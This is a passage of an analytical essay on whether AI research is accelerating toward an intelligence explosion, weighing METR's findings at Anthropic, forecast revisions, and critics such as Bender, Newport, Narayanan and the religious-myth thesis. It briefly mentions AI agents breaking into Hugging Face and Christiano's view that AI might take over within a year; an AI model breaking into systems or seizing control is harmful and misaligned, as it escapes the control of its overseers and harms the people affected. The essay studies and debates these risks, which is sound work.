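Still, the judgement deserves some weight. METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, and thought the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

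An intelligence explosion through Good's feedback loop depends on the pace of research continuing to rise, so a doubled pace is not yet an explosion. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress within the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

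### What public measures show

Sceptics reply that outsiders cannot see this acceleration. Ramez Naam, who calculated in September that the feedback loop was far too weak to sustain itself, also saw no sign that AI progress was speeding up. Noahpinion, an economics blog that published his article, later pointed out that METR had used Anthropic's own index instead of the better-known public one. Mowshowitz partly concedes the point. He thinks someone looking only at released models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace has otherwise stayed the same, but that the unreleased models make this hard to defend. The disagreement should not last long, because if METR is right, Anthropic's scores on the public index should rise just as steeply once the company releases those models.

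Over a longer period, public data do show an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several possible growth curves with past results on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since a new method can speed up progress, acceleration alone is not evidence that AI is doing the research. METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster than it is. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve more on these than on other tasks.

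OpenAI's numbers support the sceptics more strongly than the public index does. iXBT reports that on OpenAI's internal version of the index, leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's estimate since late 2024 was 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, even though its researchers rely heavily on agents. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. But if heavy use of AI were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI's rate should also have come closer to doubling. Either Anthropic gets much more out of its models than OpenAI does, or part of Anthropic's acceleration has another cause.

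### How forecasts moved in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and soon far surpasses people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, the date by which he gave it even odds, had by then already moved to 2028, and other members' medians were later. The group kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year.

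At the end of December 2025 the group pushed its dates back, and Kokotajlo spoke of "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward after coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates very little.

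Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best ones without any AI. Lifland's median for this had previously been about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

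The group calls METR's report the biggest reason for the change. From it they calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same number, 1.72. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of such a large effect by November below 4%. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched it, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

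The different methods agree partly because most of them use the same evidence. One extends the recent rate of progress, another extends Anthropic's chart of how much of its R&D it has automated, and a third extends employees' reports of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of these dates would change together. With METR's lower figure of 1.3 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of only 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026, and it would hardly justify such a large revision. Before METR's report appeared, Chan and colleagues had cited tentative extrapolations in which AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. So there were already reasons to expect rapid automation within a few years, but the revision to 2027 depends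 heavily on what METR saw at one company.

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also gave new predictions in three days of talks and in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Christiano thought very rapid progress was close and that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until security and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) were much better. Mowshowitz counts these predictions among the reactions to METR's report, so they are not fully independent support for the AI Futures Project's dates.

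Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below one half. He worried that some people had begun to expect superintelligence in 2027, which he considered only a serious possibility. He also thought the report should not have changed minds so much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Like Ord, he stressed that small errors in noisy data can greatly change the forecast. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.

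## Whether intelligence is something that can explode

The forecasts of November 2026 assume that AI capability can rise steeply and that the rise would matter. Some critics reject one of these assumptions before considering growth rates. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, deny that people and machines share a scale of intelligence on which one could overtake the other. The linguist Emily Bender denies that language models understand anything. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to become far more capable but think it will take decades to transform the world. Any one of these claims could be true while the others are false, and Thorstad's doubts about the growth itself depend on none of them.

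How much these objections count against an intelligence explosion depends on what is supposed to explode. Davidson and colleagues describe an explosion of AI progress, which one can measure by research output. Such an explosion doesn't require machines to understand their work or be intelligent in the way people are.

### One scale or many

Riemer and Peter's argument, in University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

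1. Machines can surpass human intelligence only if both kinds of intelligence lie on one scale.
2. Human intelligence is inseparable from being a living body with needs, and an AI model has neither a body nor needs.
3. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do.
4. So there is no single ladder that both are climbing, and the question of which is more intelligent has no answer.

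The first premise is too strong. A decathlete who beats a rival in all ten events is the better athlete, even if nobody agrees how to add up the points. Similarly, an AI that outdid the best humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work would be a superintelligence by the usual definition, even if nobody could rank minds on one scale. Riemer and Peter are right that there is no overall winner as long as humans and AI are each better at some kinds of work, but they don't show that this must remain so.

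The feedback loop needs even less, since it requires only skill at AI research. The objection matters more for what comes afterwards, because if abilities are largely separate, AI could become superhuman at designing AI and remain mediocre at diplomacy or medicine. Reed (2026) makes the related argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* that full automation of AI R&D would not be enough to produce superintelligence in every field. AI research could therefore accelerate even if Riemer and Peter are right, but this might not lead to a machine that surpasses people at everything.

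Riemer and Peter also point out that a language model can't learn while it runs. Training fixes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so the model learned nothing from breaking into Hugging Face. This is a good reason to reject the idea that a machine could rewrite its own mind overnight. It is a weaker objection to improvement across successive models, because each model only has to help train the next one. It matters more whether people still have to start and steer every training run, which they did in 2026.

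François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had developed a fuller version of the objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always skill at particular problems in a particular situation, shaped by body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not cope, and a child who grew up without human company would not become an inventor. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations built. Chollet concluded that a better brain alone would not bring a runaway rise in ability, because its surroundings would hold it back. He observed that no individual has designed a mind greater than their own, and said that if anyone does, it will be a whole civilisation working over generations.

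Chollet's premises are plausible, but they count more against Good's solitary machine than against current AI development. Language models are trained on a large share of the written culture that Chollet considers essential, and they work inside companies alongside engineers, software tools and thousands of other agents. If it takes a civilisation to improve AI, a vast population of AI researchers might do part of that civilisation's work. Similarly, according to the Taiwanese news report *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究* (林, 2026), Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested at a public discussion there on 9 November that large numbers of cooperating agents might amount to a form of superintelligence.

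Chollet also argued empirically that science advances at a roughly steady pace, even though it improves its own tools and attracts ever more researchers. This is a reasonable warning about diminishing returns. But better AI software adds to the number of AI researchers, which a scientific discovery does not automatically do for scientists. Whether these AI researchers can outpace the growing difficulty of research depends on r, the returns to research effort, and on the supply of chips and data, and Chollet's view of intelligence does not determine either.

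### Form without meaning

In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, distinguished the form of language from its meaning. Form is the observable part, such as the marks on a page. Meaning is the relation between those marks and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument is short:

1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
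3. Nothing can learn that relation from form alone.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes Bender's conclusion that the training task "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". The words "in principle" imply that neither a larger model nor better performance could change that conclusion.

Bender and Koller illustrated the point with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually starts to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what to say, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to anything.

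A year later Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell gave this view its popular name, "stochastic parrots". A stochastic parrot strings words together according to probability, without reference to what they mean. *The AI Con*, which Bender and Alex Hanna published in 2025, treats AI as a sales pitch and also makes claims about its capability. It predicts that AI will not replace people's jobs but will make them worse. Bender accepts that narrow applications such as spell-checkers are useful.

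A system's lack of understanding prevents it from doing the work only if the work requires understanding in Bender and Koller's sense. That is not true of all work, since people need a great deal of understanding to play chess and a chess program apparently needs none. If no performance could ever be evidence of meaning, then one cannot predict performance from a lack of meaning, and the argument has no bearing on whether AI can speed up AI research. But if a lack of meaning does lead to failures, as in the story of the bear, one can test the argument by looking for them.

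On that reading it has done badly, since current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. The first premise has also become doubtful. Transformer points out that developers no longer train models only to predict the next word. They also train them to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems step by step. An agent that writes a program, runs it and sees it crash has learned something that was not in the text it started from. Bender could reply that the error message is also text, and that the model's advice about bears comes from the many people who have written about them. A fairer test would use a problem whose answer nobody has written down.

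### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics provided several such problems in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, states that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Claude worked for a day and a half and coordinated about 60 subagents.

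Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out that this brought the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Three months later, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The first version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

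In the same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. The method taught in schools has an exponent of 3, and decades of research had lowered the best known value to about 2.37. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's 2026 article on the result.

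Quanta Magazine describes a less famous but in some ways stronger test. AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. A system that only repeated the prevailing view in its training data would have repeated the error.

These results refute the claim that such systems only rearrange known text. If every proof counts as a rearrangement of familiar symbols and earlier theorems, then human proofs do too, and the claim no longer describes a limit on machines.

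The results don't settle what understanding is, because mathematics is the subject in which a system can achieve the most with form alone. Lean checks proofs by applying rules to symbols, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. Bender could accept all these proofs and still hold that Claude does not know what a prime number is. But she could not then argue that a system needs understanding to do original research, at least in mathematics.

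### Problems without an answer key

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) notes that AI has advanced most in fields such as coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which have plenty of training data, rapid feedback and clear right answers. Constant correction keeps small errors from piling up. Even within mathematics, AI's success has been uneven. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, said after one of the year's announcements that the company's model wasn't building new branches of the subject.

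Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* makes the more radical claim that "objective" intelligence, which solves problems with clear boundaries and verifiable answers, has nothing to do with "subjective" intelligence, which deals with vague questions such as how to live a good life. It argues that AI has only the first kind, and that no amount of it will turn into the second. It also argues that intelligence tests seem to measure a single general ability only because all their questions have checkable answers. This is a good point, but it doesn't show that the two kinds are unrelated, because testing that would require a way to measure the second.

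An intelligence explosion depends on which kind of ability AI research needs. Writing faster code is clearly an objective skill. Choosing a research direction is less clearly objective, but experiments eventually show whether the choice was good, which never quite happens with the question of how to live. Research judgement may therefore be trainable, though the feedback arrives late and takes a lot of computing power to get.

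The most direct test so far comes from CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it in *At a glance*. Its researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. In the first round, the agents had six days and handled the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. For a second round, published on 20 October, CRUX used the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and gave each agent seven days and $10,000 to spend on running the model. 林 reports that the experiments were better designed, but the judges still rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had trouble responding to criticism, giving up on unproductive directions and explaining what their work contributed.

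Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them. Reviewers at leading conferences also reject most papers written by people. Still, the agents failed at the parts of research that are hardest to check, as the sceptics would predict. On the other side, Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But an agent might be good at ranking other people's ideas and still be unable to tell that its own project is failing.

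### Newport's case against present methods

Cal Newport, a professor of computer science at Georgetown, accepts that AI will keep improving at particular tasks but denies that current methods lead to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or even whether one is possible. If one is possible, he thinks it is many key innovations away, and making language models larger will not be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will find the missing innovations themselves. Newport calls this a "warmed-over version" of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s, and says it lets people discuss science-fiction scenarios without addressing the technical details.

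He went into more detail in a commentary for *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, on 19 November. As 林 summarises it, Newport named training data, scientific breakthroughs and computing power as conditions that self-improvement has yet to meet. He also drew on the theory of computation to ask people who predict superintelligence whether the problems it is supposed to solve are computable, and how much time and hardware they would take.

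Newport is right that the companies' answer assumes much of what they need to show, since an AI that can make every missing breakthrough is already close to superintelligence. But he moves too quickly from "we have no idea how" to the claim that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able" to do it. If the missing innovations are unknown, so is the time it will take to find them. The mathematical results also make it harder to assume that AI will contribute nothing to the search, though a proof of a theorem someone else has stated is easier to check than a new way for machines to learn.

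The point about computation is weaker than it seems. No algorithm can decide every mathematical statement, but AI still proved the Riemann hypothesis. A superintelligence would only have to do better than people, who have no known way around these limits either. Newport's question about time and hardware is more useful, but answering it requires measurement, not the theory of computation.

Newport also weakens his case by observing that AI is much more than language models. He mentions systems that play games, predict protein structures and drive cars, so developers have other methods to draw on. A reader of Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* replied that if language models can't reach superintelligence, researchers will look for an approach that can. Another, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models, objected strongly to treating those doubts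 as a reason not to discuss superintelligence. A contributor to *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, added that models might help find the new approach by doing theoretical research a hundred times faster than people. That could work even if the models never improved much, but it assumes that they can do such research at all.

Researchers outside AI companies also take self-improvement seriously. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably exaggerates the concern, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them through a training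 programme for AI safety researchers. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. This may be because company researchers see unreleased models, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company.

### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would still apply if every forecast of AI capability came true. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will spread in the way that those of earlier technologies did. The argument runs roughly like this:

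1. A new AI method changes the world only after companies have built products with it, people have adopted the products, and organisations and laws have adapted.
2. These later stages move at the speed of people and institutions, however fast the methods improve.
3. Earlier technologies of comparable importance took decades to go through them.
4. So AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, and people will have time to keep control of it.

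There is good evidence for the second premise. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free-tier users had been using its more advanced reasoning models on a given day, though they had access to them. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* argues that machines smarter than people already exist, but finds that daily life has changed little. AI began doing mathematicians' work before truck drivers' work, and long-distance trucking employs slightly more people than it did a decade ago.

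Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the Manhattan Project, according to a calculation that The Korea Times cites, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, told Congress that scientists alone could not have made a bomb. Intelligence needs factories, but the United States built those factories and the bomb in about three years because its government wanted them badly enough. A state or a rich company can shorten such bottlenecks from decades to years by giving them priority.

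Inside an AI company, the bottlenecks are even weaker. The company invents the method, builds the tool and uses it, so it doesn't have to wait for customers or new laws. OpenAI's researchers, for example, began using agents on a large scale within months. Taken by itself, the argument about adoption doesn't rule out an explosion of research output. At most, it implies that the rest of the world would notice the explosion late.

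Narayanan disagrees, and told O'Reilly that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to the usual pattern. His reason must be that invention depends on slow feedback from use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains this with two contrasting cases. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in history after playing against itself for about three hours. Waymo's self-driving cars go back some 20 years, but when the piece was written the company still did not offer rides on motorways or in snow, because it had to test every stage on real roads.

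Some AI research, such as making software more efficient, resembles AlphaZero's case, while other work, such as making an agent that a hospital can rely on, is closer to Waymo's. Narayanan's argument is therefore more consistent with the narrow acceleration modeled by Cunningham and colleagues than with no acceleration.

Narayanan's latest statements leave some room for an intelligence explosion. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity, though he was "not losing sleep" over self-improvement. An intelligence explosion would be such a discontinuity, so one cannot use the framework to rule it out. The original essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor regard as the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so it is compatible with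 a one-in-ten chance of something much faster. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called even existential threats to humanity valid things to worry about and said he was glad people were studying them.

The slow stages also give people less protection from harm than from disruption. A hospital has to retrain its staff before it benefits from AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can withstand accidents and attacks from any source. That makes sense at almost any speed of progress, but the same institutions are slow to adopt defences such as software updates and new procedures, while an attacker can use a better model the day it appears.

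## The charge that the singularity is a religious myth

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters about how fast AI can change the world. Other critics argue that people expect such a sudden change because the singularity is an old religious story retold with computers. In their view, people who no longer believe in God look to machines for eternal life and fear that machines will destroy them. Some of these critics only want readers to notice the resemblance, while others treat it as a reason to disregard the warnings.

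### Paradise, doom and the date

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has compared belief in the singularity with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of the religious belief: people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, the body holds the mind back because bodies learn slowly, forget and die. Kurzweil and Moravec expect technology to create a virtual world without such limits, which people will enter by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers. They expect even the dead to return, as simulations. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that both groups treat the outcome as certain, the ancient believers because they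 thought God had ordained it, and Kurzweil and Moravec because they think evolution leads to it.

Kurzweil's hope is also personal, as the science journalist Adam Becker recounts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*. Kurzweil's father, a musician, died of a heart attack when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings, and he expects AI to re-create his father from these, DNA from the grave, and living people's memories.

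Like many prophets, singularity writers give dates. Good predicted in 1962 that a computer able to design a better computer would probably exist by 1978. Kurzweil has said that from 2029 medicine will add at least a year to diligent people's life expectancy every year, and he still expects the singularity in 2045.

The best-known summary of the comparison is a joke that calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes it from a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. In the Rapture, as many evangelical Christians understand it, Christ takes the faithful up to heaven. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later took the title of their book *The Rapture of the Nerds* from MacLeod, according to *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), a page on Doctorow's website, Craphound.

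In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay that first appeared in *The Economist* in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell described a schism between two sects of believers, one that fears godlike machines and one that worships progress. He compared the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which contains the words "we believe" 113 times, to a creed. He also described "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from the rationalist community, as a modern version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the stakes are infinite. In the thought experiment, a future AI tortures people who knew it was possible but did not help to create it. Farrell suggested that both sects have an elect. The French utopian Henri de Saint-Simon once proposed that a 21-member "Council of Newton" should direct humanity's progress, and the musician Grimes has called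 for a council of AI company heads and other people who understand the technology to set AI policy.

Ruby Thelot (2026) takes the charge furthest in *The AI Apocalypse*, which divides stories about the end of the world into six stages, from a corrupt present to a final paradise, and matches each with a stage in the usual story about superintelligence. Thelot also asks who gets to be saved, since only rich people may be able to afford the technologies of escape. From the similarities between the stories, Thelot concludes that policymakers need not worry much about warnings of superintelligence, and that these are mainly interesting for the old, buried fears they reveal. Geraci never draws this conclusion, and considers the religious claims important for public debate whether or not the predictions are accurate.

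### When a motive counts against a belief

Thelot's conclusion needs an argument to connect the resemblance with the likelihood of the event. The most plausible one runs as follows:

1. Belief in a coming singularity meets a religious need, such as the wish to escape death.
2. People tend to hold beliefs that meet such a need whether or not they are true.
3. A belief that someone would hold whether or not it was true deserves little credence.
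4. So belief in a coming singularity deserves little credence.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It can be a good one, but only against people who have no other evidence. Suppose a man is so afraid of cancer that he feels ill every month. His fear is a good reason to discount the feeling, because he would feel ill even if he were healthy. But dismissing a biopsy result because he is anxious would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it.

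The charge can cancel the weight of enthusiasts' confidence in an intelligence explosion, but it can't show that their belief is false. Suppose a reader starts out giving an explosion a 10% chance. If enthusiasts would be equally convinced whether or not one was coming, their conviction is not evidence, and the reader should stay at 10%. If 90% of them would be convinced when one was coming and 60% when it was not, their conviction raises the figure to about 14%. A measurement three times as likely when an explosion was coming as when it was not would raise 10% to 25%, as long as nobody's hopes had distorted the measurement.

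The argument works well against Kurzweil's expectation of immortality. He has said that he experiences death most strongly as a tragedy, and his evidence that it can be avoided is thin. Becker points out that nobody knows how to collect memories from a living brain. Kurzweil predicted in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty, and it could not. His predicted dates of 2029 and 2045 also fall conveniently within a long human life. He was 22 in 1970, so he will be about 81 at the first date and 97 at the second.

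The charge works much less well against the claim that AI can speed up AI research. The estimates of returns to research effort and METR's measurements at Anthropic may be wrong for many reasons, but they don't depend on anyone's fear of death. Geraci also observed that most Western robotics research does not depend on religious promises. Numbers that rely heavily on judgement, such as employees' guesses about their own productivity, fall between these two cases. Hope or dread can easily influence them, so it makes sense to trust them less and look for data from people who don't share the hope.

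Disbelief can be comforting too. In early 2020 Becker saw a graph of predicted COVID-19 cases in the United States, which reached the hundreds of thousands by the end of March. He immediately looked for reasons it might be wrong, found no obvious ones, and went on with his day because the change seemed so unlikely. He tells the story to explain why "we can't just laugh off Kurzweil's ideas". If premise 2 counts against people who long for a transformed world, it also counts against people who would rather believe that their jobs, skills and familiar world are safe.

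A religious motive can help make a belief come true. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, recalls the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove the hard work that built up capital for the modern economy. Capitalism is real even if religious anxiety helped to create it. Farrell suggests that a quest for eternal life may have inspired AI models that would otherwise have seemed too speculative and expensive to build. He doubts that current methods will soon lead to self-improving AI, but he agrees with Becker that the visions are "not inherently stupid".

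### Becker's objections on the merits

Becker also disputes Kurzweil's main evidence, a chart on which the gaps between great events, from the first cells to the computer, become steadily shorter. Becker argues that a similar pattern would appear even if progress had not accelerated, because people remember the recent past in more detail. Most people can name many figures from the last century, a few from the seventeenth and hardly any from the twelfth. Kurzweil's chart also leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the periodic table, which do not fit the curve.

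Becker adds that exponential trends always end. The top speed of human travel rose exponentially from the first steam trains until 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon. Nobody has travelled faster since. Kurzweil replies that when one technology reaches its limit another takes over, but there is no guarantee that the next one will arrive on time.

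These are good objections to Kurzweil's version of the singularity. They are weaker against Good's feedback loop, which requires neither a smooth historical trend nor endless growth. Some of Becker's doubts about human-level AI also look weaker now. He argued that it is a long way off if it requires something as powerful as a brain, and he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long period of stagnation, might be near. But two years later AI was proving famous theorems without simulating a brain.

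Becker is most convincing about the paradise Kurzweil promises. Kurzweil's plans for reversing ageing and filling the universe with computers depend on tiny machines that assemble matter atom by atom. The chemist Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on molecular machines, told Becker that designing such machines by scaling down cars or bicycles is "never going to work". Even if Stoddart is right, AI could still accelerate its own development, so rejecting nearly everything that makes Kurzweil's singularity resemble heaven does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

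### Real dangers with the same plot

One way to test Thelot's inference is to apply the six stages to dangers widely accepted as real. In the table below, the AI column follows Thelot, and the other two show that the stages easily fit climate change and nuclear war as well.

| Stage | AI | Climate change | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | Imperfect bodies and minds | An economy that runs on fossil fuels | Hostile powers with large arsenals |
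| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | Scientists warn of rising temperatures | Scientists warn of annihilation |
| Tribulation | Lost jobs and social upheaval | Floods, droughts and fires | Crises and false alarms |
| Threat to survival | Superintelligence with the wrong goals | Collapse of harvests and states | Worldwide famine after a war |
| Rescue | Researchers make AI safe | Clean energy and treaties | Disarmament |
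| Paradise | Abundance and digital immortality | A society in balance with nature | Lasting peace |

A warning can resemble a religious myth and still be relevant to policy. Governments have to worry about warheads and carbon dioxide because the evidence for those dangers comes from two destroyed cities and from measurements of the atmosphere, and it would be the same if nobody had ever told the story in this form. Asteroids also sometimes hit the Earth, and Thelot's essay illustrates the rescue stage of its template with scientists who work out at the last second how to divert one.

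A defender of the comparison could answer with a distinction Geraci makes in an extract that ThePrint published. In an apocalypse, a better world replaces this one, whereas other stories simply end in destruction. Few people look forward to nuclear war because of what comes after it, but many singularity writers want superintelligence to arrive. This is a fair reason to be more suspicious of Kurzweil than of a nuclear physicist, but a weaker reason to distrust people who expect AI to kill everyone and want to stop it. Yudkowsky is a mixed case because he expects a glorious future if people get AI right and extinction if they get it wrong.

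Critics could also argue from past failures. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events, none of which has come true. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but the record is hard to apply. The list could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Most of its entries also come from religious traditions, so they are weak evidence about forecasts that use data on AI. Earlier technology forecasts are a better guide, and their record is mixed. Kurzweil said in 1990 that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, but he was wrong about detailed brain scans and carbon-nanotube chips. In 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, while some independent estimates were much lower.

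So the examples of climate change and nuclear war show only that we have to examine the evidence to find out whether the singularity is a real danger. The evidence for an intelligence explosion is clearly weaker than the evidence for global warming, and a critic who says so has a good argument that doesn't mention religion.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, trace the belief instead to a bundle of ideologies. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for this bundle. It stands for transhumanism (the wish to enhance human beings through technology), extropianism and cosmism (two related visions of posthuman life in space), singularitarianism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the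 distant future). Torres has called the bundle "a new, secular religion" that atheists invented because their lives lacked the meaning and hope of traditional faith.

On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the main thesis of their 2024 paper, that the values behind much of the race to build AGI go back to Anglo-American eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) distinguishes two waves of eugenics in a summary of the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The first tried to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. The second hoped to use genetic technology, and transhumanism grew out of it. The main link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leader of the British Eugenics Society who popularized the word in 1957. A separate account from the University of Fribourg describes Huxley as an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism.

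*The Singularity Prophets*, a 2020 essay in Current Affairs, notes that Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and has written that there are "no compelling reasons to resist" genetic selection of "the best children". It calls "human enhancement" a euphemism for eugenics without coercion. Transhumanists would answer that coercion was what made eugenics so terrible. But parents can feel pressure even without a law. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines reluctant parents choosing enhancement so that their children do not fall behind.

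This history is relevant to proposals about what a superintelligence should aim for, who should decide, or which human traits count as defects, but much less relevant to whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The idea of the feedback loop also came from mathematicians who worked on early computers. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that once machines could think, it would probably not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and Good, who had worked under him as a wartime codebreaker, described the loop without referring to Huxley's programme. Even if eugenicists had invented the idea, researchers would still have to measure r to find out whether software progress can sustain itself.

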